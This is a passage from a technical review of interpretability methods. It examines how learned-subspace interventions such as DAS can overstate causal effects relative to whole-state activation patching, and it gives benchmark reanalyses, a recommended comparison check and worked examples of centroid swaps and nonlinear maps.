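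In CausalGym's tasks on singular and plural, the whole-state patch's smaller effect doesn't seem to come from a second feature, the choice of word, working against number. The source may, for example, replace "minister" with "senators", which changes both. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, cross-entropy DAS still had a median effect of 1.20 to 2.14 times $T$, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs.

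The excess also remained on new texts that resembled the training texts. On RAVEL's held-out prompts, DAS exceeded $T$ in 223 of the 224 cases where a direction could. If a direction overshoots on every text alike, testing on new texts won't reveal it. On test sentences with different grammatical constructions, the median effect fell to 0.45 times $T$, mostly because directions could no longer overshoot.

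These experiments show that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the loss. But training with the squared error may not find the direction the model uses, because many directions can have an average effect of exactly $T$. In the three-unit network from the previous section, the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same effect as the whole state. In GPT-2, the residual stream direction had an inflated effect, even though Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence that the model uses it.

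### Earlier layers and the role of attention

In earlier layers, a patch at one token usually carries only part of what the output depends on, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the whole-state effect at each layer and part of the sentence in the six smallest models. The effect of cross-entropy DAS was significantly larger than the whole-state effect at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the difference between the texts could reach.

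Patching the whole state at one place can understate what the model does there, for instance if two words have to change together. The researchers therefore also patched each place along with one other part of the sentence and measured how much the first place added. They used this added effect as the reference where it was larger than the effect of patching the place alone on the training pairs. DAS still exceeded this stricter reference at 15,998 places. At 4,300 places, DAS had a significant positive effect but the whole-state patch did not, even by this measure. Most of those DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times $T$.

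The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source prompt has negative words in place of "sweet" and "cherished". Effects are multiples of $T$, and the whole-state column uses the stricter reference.

| Place patched | Whole state | DAS | DAS, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
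| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last activation | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Freezing attention gives every later attention head the attention weights it had in the base run. The heads can still pass on a token's changed content, but they can't attend more or less to that token. At "cherished", this removes almost all of the inflation.

The same geometry applies to attention scores. Let $a$ be the direction along which a head reads a token to compute its attention score. The whole-state patch changes the score by $a \cdot \Delta$. Swapping along $d$ changes it by $(a \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$, which can be large even when $a \cdot \Delta$ is zero. Raising a token's share of a head's attention from 1% to half takes a score increase of about 4.6. Swapping along a learned direction can sometimes raise the score that much when the whole-state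 patch doesn't, and the last token then takes in information from a word that would otherwise have received little attention.

Across all the places tested, freezing attention removed 58% of the summed excess but kept 90% of the summed whole-state effect, which shows that attention is involved. However, a predictor based on this account of attention scores did no better than simple measures, such as the size of the change in the activation, at predicting where the effect depended on attention.

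Changing the objective also helped less in earlier layers. DAS trained with a squared-error target of $T$ exceeded the whole-state effect by a median of 0.09 times $T$, compared with 0.11 for cross-entropy, because most places contribute only a fraction of $T$. CDAS has a similar problem because it is trained to match the source run's output even at a place that contributes nothing to it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz set the squared-error target to each place's own whole-state effect, the result was close to that effect, as expected.

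A comparison without any training is more informative. Outside the tasks on names, the difference of means had 0.88 times the whole-state effect, summed over all places, and the average gradient had 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times.

### What the published scores measured

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in CausalGym's released code, which swaps the token positions of base and source. This makes no difference when both texts have the same number of tokens up to the patched word, but on 19 of the 29 tasks, some patches used the wrong token.

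They corrected the code and reran those 19 tasks on the five smallest models. The median score for difference of means, which uses the difference between two group means and is the method closest to a centroid swap, rose from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state patch's score to 0.96–0.98. Linear probes reached 0.96–1.00, while PCA and k-means stayed at 0.12–0.36. Only DAS, which they retrained, consistently exceeded the whole-state patch, scoring 1.9 to 3.7 times as much.

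CausalGym controls for a method's flexibility by also training it on arbitrary labels and subtracting the resulting score from the main one. After this subtraction, DAS beats the whole-state patch on the median task only in the two smallest of the nine models.

Inflation can also make a variable seem to stay in one place longer than it does. In one CausalGym task, starting a sentence with "No" instead of "The" allows the word "any" later. In Pythia-1B, DAS at that first word still has an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 times $T$ in layers 6 to 8, where the whole-state patch has at most 0.06. But the whole-state patches agree with the benchmark's broader conclusion that the information moves from the first word to later words and then to the verb.

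The sentiment direction is a weaker example than it first appears. Rerunning the original code on the same model gave a score of 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Across seven models the scores ranged from 79% to 199%, and no interval lay entirely above 100%. The code also trains the direction at a single adjective but tests it at every token of a layer, so the direction was never trained to produce the effect that the published score measures.

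### Comparing a learned effect with the whole-state effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a three-step check for any learned effect:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same place, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, and give its uncertainty.
2. Report the learned effect divided by the whole-state effect. Attribute any clear excess over 1 to the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about that place.
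3. If the whole-state effect isn't clearly above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that place.

They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. A ratio below 1 isn't evidence against a method, because the whole-state figure may include effects that the place produces jointly with another part of the sentence.

For the film and sport texts, the whole-state patch is the right reference only after "Subject:". The patch transfers the judgement as well as the topic, so after "Verdict:" the reference for a topic swap is an unchanged output. The experimenter should report logit differences as well as IIA, because accuracy can't rise above 100% and so can miss the inflation. In 317 of the 1,103 inflated cases at the last activation, DAS and the whole-state patch both got every pair right.

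The check has limits, most of which Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge. The theory is a first-order approximation, and DAS had a larger effect than the maximum it predicts at 4,894 places in earlier layers. Their experiments used one-dimensional subspaces and base models without instruction tuning. The whole-state patch covers only the last token of each part of a sentence, so it can miss information that the model carries in earlier tokens. The results come from swaps and may not hold for ablation or steering.

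The check also doesn't settle the earlier dispute over what counts as a faithful explanation, because Wu and colleagues could still regard an inflated effect as a real fact about how the network responds to interventions.

### When a centroid swap exceeds the whole

The same addition applies to centroids and offsets. The whole change from base to source is

$$s - b = (\mu_j - \mu_i) + (r_s - r_b)$$

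so to first order the centroid and offset effects add up to the whole-state effect. The two changes needn't be perpendicular for this. If a centroid swap has a larger effect than the whole-state patch, the offset change must be pushing the answer the other way. (Exactly, the two effects differ from the whole by the interaction measured in the two-by-two test.)

This can happen in the six invented points. Suppose the score for "sport" over "film" is simply the first coordinate minus 5.

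| Base and source | Whole-state effect | Centroid effect | Offset effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 3 (film), text 4 (sport) | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Text 2 (film), text 5 (sport) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Text 1 (film), text 6 (sport) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Average over all nine film–sport pairs | 6 | 6 | 0 |

For the first pair, the centroid swap has 150% of the effect of swapping the whole state, even though nothing was trained. Text 3 is the film text closest to sport, and text 4 is the sport text closest to film. For example, text 3 could be a review of a boxing film, and text 4 could describe a match as a thriller. The centroid swap adds the full difference between the average film text and the average sport text, which is larger than the difference between these two texts.

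The offset effects cancel when averaged over all pairs, because the offsets in each region average to zero. The average centroid effect should then match the average whole-state effect, if the later layers are sensitive to roughly the same direction for all the texts. If the average centroid effect is clearly larger, possible causes are an unbalanced selection of pairs, centroids computed from different texts than those in the pairs, or a large interaction.

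This is another reason to restrict DAS to the directions spanned by the centroids, as suggested earlier. With two topics, that span is a single line, so training can't choose a direction that inflates the effect. A few extra directions may add little. In 2,048 dimensions, with $\varphi$ at 80 degrees, a subspace containing the average difference and seven random directions allows an effect about 1.03 times that of the whole activation, compared with 3.38 times without the restriction. However, centroid differences for other topics aren't random, and could allow a larger effect if the later layers are sensitive to those directions.

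### Maps that can fit almost any hypothesis

DAS uses a rotation, which preserves lengths, so its swap can never move the activation further than the whole-state patch does. This limit does not apply to methods that replace the rotation with a more flexible map.

*Causal abstraction*, the theory behind these tests, doesn't require the map to be linear, and there is growing evidence that models store some information nonlinearly. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) warns that allowing nonlinear maps may make the analysis vacuous. If the map only has to be reversible, any network can be matched to any algorithm. Roughly speaking, such a map can turn each combination of swapped coordinates back into whichever activation produces the output the algorithm predicts, so the researcher credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

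Even with a linear map, swapping part of an activation can change the output a lot. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, the base is (−1, 0), the source is (1, 0), and the output is the second coordinate. With the best rotation, a swap raises the output by 1. We can instead write each activation as $p\,(1, 10) + q\,(0, 1)$. The base then has $p = -1$ and $q = 10$, and the source has $p = 1$ and $q = -10$. Swapping only $p$ gives $(1, 10) + 10\,(0, 1) = (1, 20)$, which raises the output by 20. A larger number in place of the 10 in the first vector would raise it further.

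In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that this happens in real models. They tested for an invented rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Their map was a rotation followed by an unconstrained linear transformation of two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, it produced strong effects that matched the invented rule. It did this by using a direction that separates male from female subjects to move activations along a direction that controls the verb. Rotations alone had weaker and less consistent effects.

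The second direction doesn't have to be dormant. The model may use it all the time to choose between "is" and "are", but not to respond to gender. A patched activation can therefore look quite normal.

They found the same pattern for a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Removing the two dimensions they had found with their map in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although other components could have compensated for the loss.

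In another example, they used the difference between texts about food and texts about entertainment to change the sentiment of the output. A researcher who saw only that this swap worked could conclude that the model derives sentiment from topic. Comparing the result with a whole-state patch guards against this mistake if the two texts express the same sentiment. Patching the whole state should then leave the output's sentiment unchanged, so if patching a learned topic subspace changes it, the patch is producing an effect that the model itself doesn't.
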